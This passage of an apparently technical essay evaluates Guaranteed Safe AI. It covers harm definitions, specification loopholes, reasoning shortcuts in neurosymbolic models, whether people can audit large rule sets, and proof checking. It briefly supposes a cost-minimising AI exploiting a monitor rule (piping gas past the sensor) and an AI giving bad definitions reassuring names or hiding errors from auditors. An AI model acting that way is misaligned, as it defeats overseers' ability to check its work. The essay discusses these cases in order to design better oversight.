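Richens and colleagues instead compare an action with a *default action*, such as leaving a patient untreated. Suppose that half of all untreated patients die of a disease. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but doctors prefer the first. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern work out how many patients each treatment harms under the two definitions:

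| Choice | Patients who survive | Harmed, with "no treatment" as the default action | Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Under Treatment 2, 20% of patients die, and half of them would have survived without it, which gives 10%. Under Treatment 1, 20% die, and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, which gives 16%. Without treatment, 50% die, and 92% of them would have survived under at least one of the treatments, which gives 46%.

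Both definitions explain why doctors prefer Treatment 1. But Beckers and colleagues object that with "no treatment" as the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues can answer this objection because they weigh harm against benefit. If harm counts less than three times as much as survival, their formula still favours Treatment 2 over no treatment. A safety specification that limits only harm gives no weight to benefit. The example in ARIA's founding thesis, which compared the AI's actions with doing nothing, has this weakness.

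Formal definitions of harm work better when harm can mean only one thing. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers systems that help an expert choose an answer. Harm occurs only if the expert would have been right without the system. The user sets a limit on the average harm, and under certain assumptions this average can be estimated or bounded from observed data. This kind of definition could be used directly in a specification, but it doesn't cover a patient who suffers because the expert and the system were both wrong.

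Another idea is to infer people's preferences from their choices. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, no matter how much is collected, fit several different sets of preferences. Someone who always takes the stairs may like exercise or fear lifts, and an AI that has seen only the choices can't tell which. People also usually can't read the learned preferences, so they can't correct them line by line.

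### When an AI searches for loopholes

A rough definition may be good enough until something optimises against it. This is *Goodhart's law*, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the chemical plant, almost any ordinary plan that keeps the monitor's reading low also keeps the air clean. Suppose a filter costs £1 million, running the plant at half speed costs £3 million, and a pipe to the south fence costs £10,000. All three satisfy the rule about the monitor, so an AI that minimises cost will choose the pipe.

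A GS AI specification only has to describe the states to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI must be able to satisfy it completely, so that the AI gains nothing by pushing further. This helps, because an AI rewarded for lowering the monitor's reading would keep looking for ways to lower it, while one with a fixed limit can stop there. But the second AI still has to do its task as cheaply as possible, so it will favour any loophole that saves money.

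With a world model, the rule can refer to the gas itself instead of the monitor, so the owners can close this loophole by limiting the total amount of gas that leaves the plant through any opening. The rule is more cautious than necessary, since it forbids releasing gas even when the wind would carry it harmlessly away. This caution makes the rule much harder to exploit, but it covers only the gases that somebody thought to list.

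AI could help find what a specification is missing. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. TiCoder already does something similar for small programs. If the specification is meant to contain a powerful AI, the search would have to be about as good at finding loopholes as that AI. If it found none, people would not know whether none were left or the search was too weak.

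*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that explicit specifications have the advantage that people can read and debate them, just as they can explicit assumptions about the world. Rulebooks support this argument, because anyone can see which rule takes priority and object. But reading a specification does not reliably reveal its errors. The experts who approved GPT-4's two-line specification for common elements missed a serious gap, and a specification for a power grid would be far longer.

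A contest could provide better evidence. One team would write a specification for a simulated plant or road network, and others would use the strongest available AI to search for plans that meet the specification but that independent engineers consider unsafe. Treating the simulator as the real world would keep errors in the world model from affecting the result. If the AI found no more such plans after a few rounds of repairs, and the specification still allowed most useful plans, sceptics would have to accept that safety can be written down for that setting. If every repair left another loophole, or the repairs blocked most useful work, advocates would have good reason to limit their claims to properties like memory safety. The contest would not work for "do no harm", because the judges would first have to agree on whether the officer harmed the soldier.

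## Do the symbols mean what the rules assume?

Even a rule without loopholes can fail if its symbols don't match the world. "If there is a pedestrian, stop" protects people only if the car's symbol "pedestrian" is true whenever somebody is on the road, and a neural network usually sets that symbol from camera images. A proof that the car stops whenever the symbol is true doesn't show that the network applies the symbol correctly.

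*Symbol grounding* is the task of connecting symbols to the right things. Neurosymbolic systems can fail at it without anyone noticing, because engineers often train them only on final answers. A driving dataset may record that the driver stopped, but not whether the reason was a person or a traffic light. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analyse these failures, called *reasoning shortcuts*, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In a reasoning shortcut, the network fits the training answers as well as possible, but its symbols don't have their intended meaning. More training on the same kind of data therefore won't correct them.

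### Right answers from wrong symbols

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network reads pictures of two handwritten bits, and a program calculates the exclusive-or from the result. If the network swaps 0 and 1, this happens:

| Bits in the pictures | Correct answer | Network's reading | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
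| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right even though every bit is wrong. The table covers all possible inputs, so a larger dataset of pictures and answers would not reveal the mistake.

Marconato and colleagues give a more worrying example. A car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Its network confuses the two, but the car still stops correctly. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

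| On the road | Network's reading | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives on, but should stop |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stops, correctly | Stops, but could drive on |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly |
| Neither | Neither | Drives on, correctly | Drives on, correctly |

The ambulance obeys its rules, given what its network outputs. A constraint layer would not prevent the accident, because "red light, emergency, drive on" is a valid combination. The confusion also undermines the explanations that make neurosymbolic systems attractive. The car's log would record a red light as the reason for stopping on a road with no traffic lights.

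### Counting the wrong meanings

In the exclusive-or task, a network can read pictures of 0, 0 as either 0, 0 or 1, 1 without changing the answer. It has two such choices for each of the four inputs, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways of reading the pictures always give the right answer, and all but the intended one are shortcuts.

More generally, if M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, there are Mᴹ ways to map them to one another, and the total is the product of these numbers over all answers. In the driving example, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "drive on", which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 ways. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. If each of the four combinations led to a different answer, there would be no shortcuts.

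This count assumes that the training data include every combination and that the network can learn any mapping. Marconato and colleagues identify four things that determine the number of shortcuts: the rules, the data, the training objective and the network's design.

The network's design can rule out many of these shortcuts. If engineers use the same network to read each bit separately, it has to treat a 0 the same way wherever it occurs, and the full swap is the only one of the 15 shortcuts that still works. With three bits, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, even the swap fails, because it turns 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1 and changes the answer from 0 to 1. This remedy is much harder to apply to a street scene, because the pedestrian and the traffic light are in the same image. Engineers can't give the network only the part with the pedestrian unless something has already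 found the pedestrian.

For digit addition, a network that reads each image separately has no shortcuts if the data include every pair of digits. Two 7s sum to 14, for example, so the network has to read each one as 7. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey last revised in August 2026, describes a mathematical guarantee that in such cases a network that gets few sums wrong also misreads few digits. But with two images, the limit on misread digits shrinks only with the square root of the error rate for sums, so making the limit ten times lower takes a hundred times fewer wrong sums.

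Leaving out some pairs brings the shortcuts back. One of the 2023 experiments used only these sums, with the digits in either order:

- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9

Every pair has one digit below 5 and one that is 5 or higher. A network can therefore swap 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, and get every sum right while misreading all ten digits. For example, it would read 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which is still 12.

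Weaker training signals allow even simpler mistakes. Marra and colleagues describe a version of digit addition in which the network is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 satisfies this rule. The same solution satisfies the rule in MultiplexNet's addition task, which may be one reason MultiplexNet's success depended heavily on the random starting parameters.

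Nobody can count shortcuts by hand for realistic tasks, so a program called countrss translates the problem into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. It assumes that the network reads each concept separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two digits that can be swapped without breaking any sum. According to the survey, it also gives a procedure for checking whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. Ruling out simple swaps of two values is necessary to ensure that only those meanings are allowed, but it is not sufficient.

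### How often networks learn them

Even when a shortcut exists, a network may not learn it. Marconato and colleagues tested how often this happens with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a method based on fuzzy logic. They gave the networks every combination of inputs and kept only those that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Networks that processed all their inputs together learned a shortcut every time on three-bit exclusive-or and in 83% to 100% of cases on digit addition, depending on the method. Networks that processed each input separately never learned one.

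They then used incomplete data, with networks that read each digit separately. The scores below, out of 100, combine how many cases of a category the network finds with how often its reports are correct.

| Task | Method | Score for answers | Score for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
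| Only 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3 | DeepProbLog | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| | Semantic loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 67.4 | 0.0 |

A system that scores over 99% on its answers and almost zero on its symbols is a clear example of the problem. But the researchers chose these pairs because they allow shortcuts, so we can't infer from the results how common the problem is elsewhere.

BDD-OIA, a more realistic test, consists of dashcam images, each labeled for four possible actions and 21 concepts such as "red light", "person" and "road clear". DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score, because a network trained directly on the concept labels reached just 60.3. Some of those labels are poor, especially the ones for turning left. The difference of about 21 points between the two concept scores is a better estimate of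 the harm from training on actions alone. By the researchers' formula, the number of mappings that give only correct actions on this task has more than 900 digits.

The rsbench library, published by Bortolotti and colleagues in 2024, makes such comparisons easier. It includes countrss and a set of tasks in which the true concepts always determine the answer, so a wrong answer can't be due to a missing concept. Its developers also proposed a measure of *concept collapse*, the share of available symbols that a network never uses. Some networks in the experiment with even and odd pairs used only three of the ten digits, a collapse of 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Reading every digit as 3, 5 or 7 is enough to get all the sums right. But the collapse is 0 for the network that swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on, although it misreads every digit. Only a comparison with the true concepts reveals this, so checking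 a system's answers alone does not test for shortcuts.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. For the even and odd pairs, labels for just two digits, 4 and 9, should be enough. If 4 means 4, then 6 must mean 6 for their sum to be 10, and the other even digits follow in the same way. In practice, the labels alone hardly helped two of the three methods:

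| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

These scores are for digits. The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often. Combined with the labels, it fixed two of the methods. It is less suitable for driving, because pedestrians don't appear in half of all images. The failure of labels alone matters for guarantees because it means training can miss the intended solution even when a task has no shortcuts in theory.

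On BDD-OIA, concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Labelling is also expensive. A very flexible network could learn the right meanings for the labelled combinations of concepts and the wrong ones for the rest. BDD-OIA's 21 yes-or-no concepts allow up to two million combinations, but it has only 16,000 training images. A cheaper version gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and makes it compare new images with them. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, this prevented all shortcuts on several artificial tasks but not on BDD-OIA.

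Training on several tasks at once works very well if the tasks complement each other. A network trained only on the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3 can get them all right while reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. This misreading fails if the network must also get the products right, because 1 × 3 = 3 becomes 0 × 4 = 0. In the 2023 experiments, the digit scores rose from 0 to between 98.3 and 99.8 when the networks learned both tasks. But the survey shows that some extra tasks, such as asking which of two digits is larger, can still leave shortcuts. For the car, the ambulance's rule would be an ideal second task, but engineers would need training examples of emergencies with pedestrians on the road.

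Sometimes an extra rule has the same effect. If the rules say that a traffic light is never red and green at once, a network can no longer output "red light" when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light. This works only if the training data includes such scenes and someone notices which rule is missing.

Reconstruction adds a second network that redraws the image from the symbols and some information about style. This discourages the first network from using one symbol for two things, and it needs no labels. In the two-bit task, it cuts the number of shortcuts from 15 to 3. One of the three is the full swap, since a network can still redraw a 0 from a symbol called "1". On the even and odd pairs, reconstruction alone didn't improve the digit predictions, and it made the sum predictions worse for two of the methods. Redrawing a complex street scene is also much harder than redrawing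 a digit.

BEARS, which some of the same researchers published in 2024, is designed to make the system uncertain about the symbols affected by any remaining shortcuts. It uses an ensemble, a group of networks that all give good answers. Suppose one network reads a shape as a pedestrian and another reads it as a red light. Averaging their outputs gives each reading a probability of 50%, although both networks give a high probability that the car should stop. An ambulance with this information could treat any likely pedestrian as a pedestrian. Engineers could also use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label.

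Using an ensemble requires no concept labels, but it takes more computation and doesn't identify which meaning is right. If networks that fit a task perfectly disagree, the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, has the same aim but uses a diffusion model instead of an ensemble.

Researchers have tested four of the remedies compared in the survey on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and the entropy penalty, and none prevented all shortcuts.

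### Do large pretrained models have the same fault?

A large vision-language model, which processes both images and text, has already learned to associate the word "pedestrian" with pictures of people. Engineers can therefore use it as a concept detector without training it on driving decisions. This avoids the usual cause of reasoning shortcuts, which is learning concepts from a rule such as "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", where a model can confuse the two and still make the right decision. If engineers later fine-tune the model on driving decisions alone, it could again learn to confuse them, although it would start with roughly the right meanings.

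The survey notes that pretrained detectors can get even basic concepts wrong, and that using them to label training data passes these errors on to the new network. Marra and colleagues similarly warn that concepts taken from a pretrained model may inherit its mismatches in meaning. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025), a system that builds rules from the visual concepts such a model finds, uses the model only to identify simple attributes, because 2023 research found these models good at attributes but weaker at relationships between them. Current models may be better, but the symbol "person on the road" is probably still easier to ground than "person about to step in front of the car".

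Better answers don't show that a system's symbols mean what its rules assume. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) combined pretrained models with symbolic programs and improved results by up to 13.5% on average across its datasets, which is good evidence that the combination is useful. To find out whether the symbols are right, researchers would have to measure the accuracy of each concept, ideally before and after fine-tuning on the final task.

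### What a specification can rely on

A GS AI specification inherits all these problems if it contains neural predicates. Say a verifier has proved that the car fails to stop at most once in 1,000 times when "pedestrian" is true, but the network misses 2% of pedestrians. If the car never stops for those, the risk for a real pedestrian can be as high as

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

or about 2.1%. Making the proof ten times stronger would lower this only to 2.0%. The accuracy of the detector is the limit, and tests of whether the car stops at the right times can't measure it if the network confuses pedestrians with red lights.

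Some proposals at least make the weak points visible. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes a factory robot that records the source of every fact and its confidence in it. A vision-language model might estimate with a confidence of 0.70 that a screw has an M3 thread, while the hole's thread size comes from the design files with a confidence of 1. The robot may tighten the screw only if the sizes match, and its planner can refuse to rely on uncertain facts. The design is sensible but has not been tested experimentally, and a confidence of 0.70 is useful only if the model is right about 70% of the time when it gives that figure.

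Designers can also write rules that need fewer distinctions. Seshia and colleagues' rule about keeping a minimum distance from every object works even if the network can't tell a person from a lamp post, as long as it detects that something is there. The ambulance rule is dangerous because it depends on a distinction that training never required the network to make. So for every distinction in a specification, engineers should be able to point to training data or labels that would have shown if the network got it wrong.

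A proof that the training task allows only one set of meanings helps, but the experiment with 4 and 9 shows why it isn't enough. The network also needs to be tested on images with concept labels that were not used in its training. By the same arithmetic as for other tests, if it detects about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. The test images should include many pedestrians at green lights and on roads without lights, where a network that has only learned when cars stop is most likely to give the wrong symbol.

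## Do learned rules and programs stay readable at realistic scale?

Even when every symbol has the right meaning, people still have to read the rules that use it. A small program can check a GS AI proof, but people have to notice a wrong specification or a forgotten second heater. Much of the case for explicit symbols rests on the hope that people can catch such errors by reading the rules.

Researchers often take for granted that learned rules are readable. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) says an advantage of inductive logic programming, which learns if-then rules from examples, is that "learned hypotheses are logic programs, so they are comprehensible by humans". Chiatti and colleagues say only that they expect people to be able to interpret learned rules. For Marra and colleagues, readability requires that the reasoning be of limited complexity and that the symbols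 have the same meaning in the network and the rules. Several teams have tested how much complexity people can cope with.

### What an auditor has to do

Suppose an AI learns three rules for the vent on a chemical tank:

1. If the temperature is above 50°C, close the vent.
2. Otherwise, if the pressure is above 8 bar, open the vent.
3. Otherwise, leave the vent as it is.

It is easy to read a single rule here or follow one decision. At 55°C and 9 bar, rule 1 applies, so the vent closes. Predicting what the system will do in general is harder, because no single rule states that the vent opens only when the pressure is above 8 bar *and* the temperature is at most 50°C. It is harder still to find the mistake, which is that a tank that is both hot and under high pressure keeps its vent closed and may burst. Each rule looks sensible by itself (hot gas might damage a filter behind the vent), and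 the fault is in their order.

Faults like this involve pairs of rules, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rules. Three rules form 3 pairs, ten rules form 45, and 300 rules form 44,850.

### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards with a second model. If the second model sometimes disagrees with the black box, some of its explanations are wrong, and if it never disagrees, people could use it instead of the black box. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns.

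One of Rudin's examples is a rule list that a computer learned from criminal records. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone of any age with more than three. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts that may draw on more than 130 factors. A lawyer can see immediately that the rules predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, and can challenge this. The lawyer can't check COMPAS in the same way because its formula is secret.

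People can also use learned rules that they could not have found themselves. In 1988 the AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed this as a standard for machine learning. He called a learner "strong" if it expresses what it has learned in symbols, and "ultra-strong" if it also teaches this to people, so that they do better than if they had studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this makes the quality of an explanation measurable.

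*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first such measurement. The 43 participants were cognitive science students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. They were tested on an invented chemistry whose hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent" in a family tree. Of the 22 students who tried to work out the rule from examples, 13 wrote down an answer and one was right. The 21 who had not found the rule averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. They then saw four rules learned by a program called Metagol, and averaged 5.24 on similar questions. Another 21 students, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

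This is good evidence that a short learned program can teach people something they can't work out alone. The size of the gain is less certain, because five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points, and some students may have given up. Because the rules were correct, the experiment tested whether students could apply them but not whether they would notice a faulty one.

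### Length is a poor measure of difficulty

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students four family relations written as logic programs. Some versions spelled out every combination of mothers and fathers, while others introduced an extra symbol that meant "parent". Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's length by counting every occurrence of a predicate or variable, which gives the following figures:

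| Relation | Length, spelled out | Length with "parent" | Mean score out of 7, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

"Ancestor" has a short definition, but students found it by far the hardest relation to recognise. The definition refers to itself, because somebody's ancestors are their parents and the ancestors of their parents. Only 32 of the 78 students recognised it, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent". All students saw the relations in the same order, so practice may have helped with "great-grandparent" and tiredness may have hurt with "ancestor". Still, limiting length alone would not make programs readable.

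The extra symbol cut "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three. It helped only slightly, and only when the other symbols had meaningless names, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Students who recognised the relation scored much higher. On "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. People seem to understand a program by matching it to something they already know, so concepts that an AI invents and that have no ordinary name may be hard to understand.

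### When explanations make people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that learned rules can do harm. Their Island Game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Nine territories lie on three islands, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is just to threaten to win in two places at once and leave the opponent no threat, but the three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full.

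The researchers turned the rules into text and pictures for 29 people recruited online. Another 29 practised on similar positions and learned only which moves were right. The explanations made no difference in positions that could be won in one move and improved play in those that took two (p = 0.028). When a win took three moves, people who received the explanation got worse (p = 0.005). After correcting for the three comparisons (p < 0.05/3, or 0.017), the harm remains significant but the benefit does not. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect.

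Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation has to fit a "cognitive window". First of all, it must save people effort compared with solving the problem directly, which a rule for winning in one move doesn't. It must also come from a set of possible rules that is small enough for people to search. For programs of n clauses, they estimate the size of this set as

mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

where m is the number of templates for a clause, p the number of basic symbols and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. Two clauses allow about a thousand programs, four about a million and seven about 34 billion.

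When participants described their own strategies in writing, the online group rarely covered more than two clauses of the three-move rule, and a group of students rarely covered more than four. Ai and colleagues take these figures as the limits of what each group can absorb. The estimate is rough because it comes from the same data used to test the theory, there were only 13 students, and describing a strategy is harder than following one. But even a limit ten times higher would be far below the size of a power grid model.

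### Slower, but not less accurate

A larger experiment was kinder to long rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, after excluding mainly those who failed the practice questions. The participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble learned ones, and varied them in several ways:

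| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more item in each conclusion | About 2 seconds |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| Defining concepts separately by name, instead of spelling them out where they occur | 8 to 13 seconds |

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. In Lage and colleagues' experiment on rule length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether changing one fact would affect the answer than to predict the answer itself, and they made more mistakes. Auditors need to ask this kind of question, for example whether the vent would still open if the tank were hotter.

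The longest rule sets in this experiment had ten lines, plus any definitions. Ammann mentions an AI model that recreated a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. Reading every line of a program that size to answer one question would take more than four hours at one second per line. Engineers search the code and run it instead, so experiments on short rule sets can't show how well engineers would do on long ones.

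Layout also affects how well people understand rules. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, had people solve problems with decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of rules. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables. So if people struggle with a set of rules, the same content may be clearer in another form. But a full table needs an entry for every combination of conditions, so ten yes-or-no conditions require 1,024 entries.

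These experiments tested whether people could use a model, but none asked them to find a mistake in it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer to testing this in a study of flat prices, in which some participants could see a model's simple formula. Those who saw it were better at predicting the model's output but worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, possibly because the extra information distracted them. The formula was a weighted sum, not a set of rules, but the result suggests that we shouldn't assume people can audit a model because they can follow it.

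A rule's plausibility is also an unreliable guide. In about 3,000 crowdsourced judgements of learned rules, people had no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains they slightly preferred longer ones. Adding a condition to a rule makes it apply to fewer cases, but can also make it sound better informed. Someone could therefore disguise a bad rule by adding conditions to it.

### From three rules to tens of millions

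Published examples of readable models tend to be tiny. For example, Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues built a list for predicting strokes that has six rules and a default. By contrast, Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is a very large collection of common-sense knowledge in formal logic.

| System | Size | Main author |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's arrest predictions | 3 rules and a default | Learning algorithm |
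| Muggleton and colleagues' chemistry | 4 rules | Learning algorithm |
| Stroke predictions | 6 rules and a default | Learning algorithm |
| Winning the Island Game in three moves | 7 clauses | Learning algorithm |
| PoE-World's model of one Atari game | Hundreds of small programs | Language model |
| Bioinformatics toolkit | 16,000 lines | AI coding agent |
| Cyc | Tens of millions of assertions | Mostly people |

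These units aren't equivalent, but even a model of a simple video game is far larger than the rule sets that researchers have tested on people. In his 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton argues that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. In one sense he discusses, a model is transparent if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and nobody can do this for thousands of rules.

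Lipton is right about predicting a system's overall behaviour. But large logic programs still have an advantage over large networks for single decisions. A computer can list the rules that led to a conclusion, and a person can dispute any of them, which isn't possible with a network's parameters.

PoE-World is harder to follow because each prediction combines many programs, even though each program is easy to read. In the earlier example of a player standing against a wall, someone who read only the first program would expect the player to move left, but the combined model predicts that the player will stay still. Symbolic parts therefore don't guarantee that a person can easily follow even one decision.

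Lenat's team maintained Cyc, a symbolic system, for decades and found that they couldn't keep all of it consistent. They divided it into contexts, called microtheories, which only have to be consistent internally. One microtheory can contain the claim that Dracula is a vampire, while another contains the claim that vampires don't exist. General theorem proving was also too slow, so the team added more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs.

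Even at this size, Cyc can show the chain of assertions behind an answer. But nobody could audit all of its assertions. At ten seconds each, reading ten million would take one person about 14 working years, without comparing any two. Contexts also create a new kind of mistake, in which the system reaches a wrong answer by using a correct assertion in the wrong context. A specification for one chemical plant would be far smaller than Cyc, but a world model that covers how people, machines and diseases affect each other might be as large.

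### Remedies, and what they ask people to trust

Dividing a system into modules reduces the number of comparisons an auditor has to make. Suppose engineers split 300 rules into 30 modules of ten, which exchange information only through short, stated interfaces. The auditor then has to check 45 pairs of rules in each module, or 1,350 in total, plus 435 pairs of modules, instead of 44,850 pairs of rules. But the auditor has to trust that the modules don't affect each other in any other way. A verifier can check this for the software, but two modules that never exchange data may still affect each other physically, for example by controlling valves on the same tank.

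Naming a concept helps people who already know it or have time to learn it. This may be why naming concepts slowed Lage and colleagues' participants, who met new concepts in question after question. Ai and Langer (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught beginners merge sort, a method that sorts a list by splitting it, sorting the parts and merging them. Introducing the concepts in order of increasing complexity improved understanding, and some people rediscovered the idea of splitting a problem into parts. An auditor of a large specification might therefore need training in its concepts before starting work.

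Names can also mislead. If a specification says "if the pressure is dangerous, open the vent", a reader may not check the definition of "dangerous" and so miss that the threshold is 80 bar when it should be 8. An AI trying to hide a flaw could give a bad definition a reassuring name.

Another remedy is to check the rules with a solver instead of reading them. An auditor could use the solver to check whether the vent can ever be closed above 8 bar. The solver would return a counterexample, such as 55°C and 9 bar, and the auditor would see the fault immediately. This seems the most promising approach for large systems, because the solver does the searching. TiCoder's questions about concrete cases helped developers in a similar way, though only with short programs. However, a solver checks only the properties that someone specifies.

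Ammann wants tools that flag edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions unprompted. They would also record where each choice came from, so that an auditor could find out who changed a limit from 8 bar to 80, and why. Her stated goal is for a small team to audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. The team would depend on the tools to select the cases that matter. This dependence could become very strong, because ARIA also plans to store programs and proofs in structures designed for AI agents rather than as ordinary text, so people would see them only through the tools' displays.

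AI-written summaries are the most convenient remedy, but they require the most trust. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether they help people learn. Language models summarised a learned logic program in ordinary language, and other language models scored the summaries. The researchers then compared people who received these explanations with people who received short expert-written ones and people who learned from examples alone. In the paper's subtitle, they write that the AI-written explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching the strategy. A high score from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that people will understand an explanation.

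Better language models will probably write better summaries, but an auditor also needs to know that a summary leaves out nothing important. "The vent opens when the pressure is high" summarizes the three rules clearly but omits the exception that could burst the tank. To check for omissions, the auditor has to go back to the rules or use a solver to check whether the summary ever conflicts with them. The solver can do this only if the summary is written as a formal statement.

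### Planting errors

Researchers could directly test the question that matters most for GS AI, which is whether people find mistakes in large specifications and models. They could write specifications of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rules for a simulated power grid and plant a dangerous error in half of them. The errors would include wrong numbers, missing exceptions, misleading names and rules in the wrong order. Professional engineers would have a fixed time to decide whether each specification was safe. Some would get only the rules, others would also get a solver or AI-written summaries, and a control group could run the system but not see any rules.

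The experiment needs a control group of engineers who can only run the system. If engineers who can also read the rules find no more errors, readability adds nothing to ordinary testing. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because an auditor could catch every error by rejecting everything. They should include errors that a capable AI has tried to hide, since accidental mistakes are probably easier to find.

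Such a study would have to be large to support a strong guarantee. Even if auditors found all the errors in 100 faulty specifications, we could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 3% of such errors. Two auditors who each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but they would probably miss more, because a well-hidden error is likely to fool both.

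If engineers with good tools still found nearly all the errors at 10,000 rules, advocates could reasonably claim that people can audit their proposed specifications. If engineers with the same tools did no better than the control group beyond a few dozen rules, the assumptions in a GS AI system would be explicit but, in practice, almost as hard to check as those inside a neural network.

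## Can proofs be produced at the scale required?

People have to read a specification to find its mistakes, but a small program can check the proof that a system meets it. GS AI could therefore use proofs a million lines long that no person could follow, but a person or an AI would first have to find them.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Suppose we want to know whether 8,051 is prime. If we divide it by each prime in turn, we need 23 divisions before we find that 83 goes into it exactly. But if someone gives us the equation 83 × 97 = 8,051, a single multiplication shows that the number isn't prime. This check is equally reliable whether the equation came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a deceptive AI.

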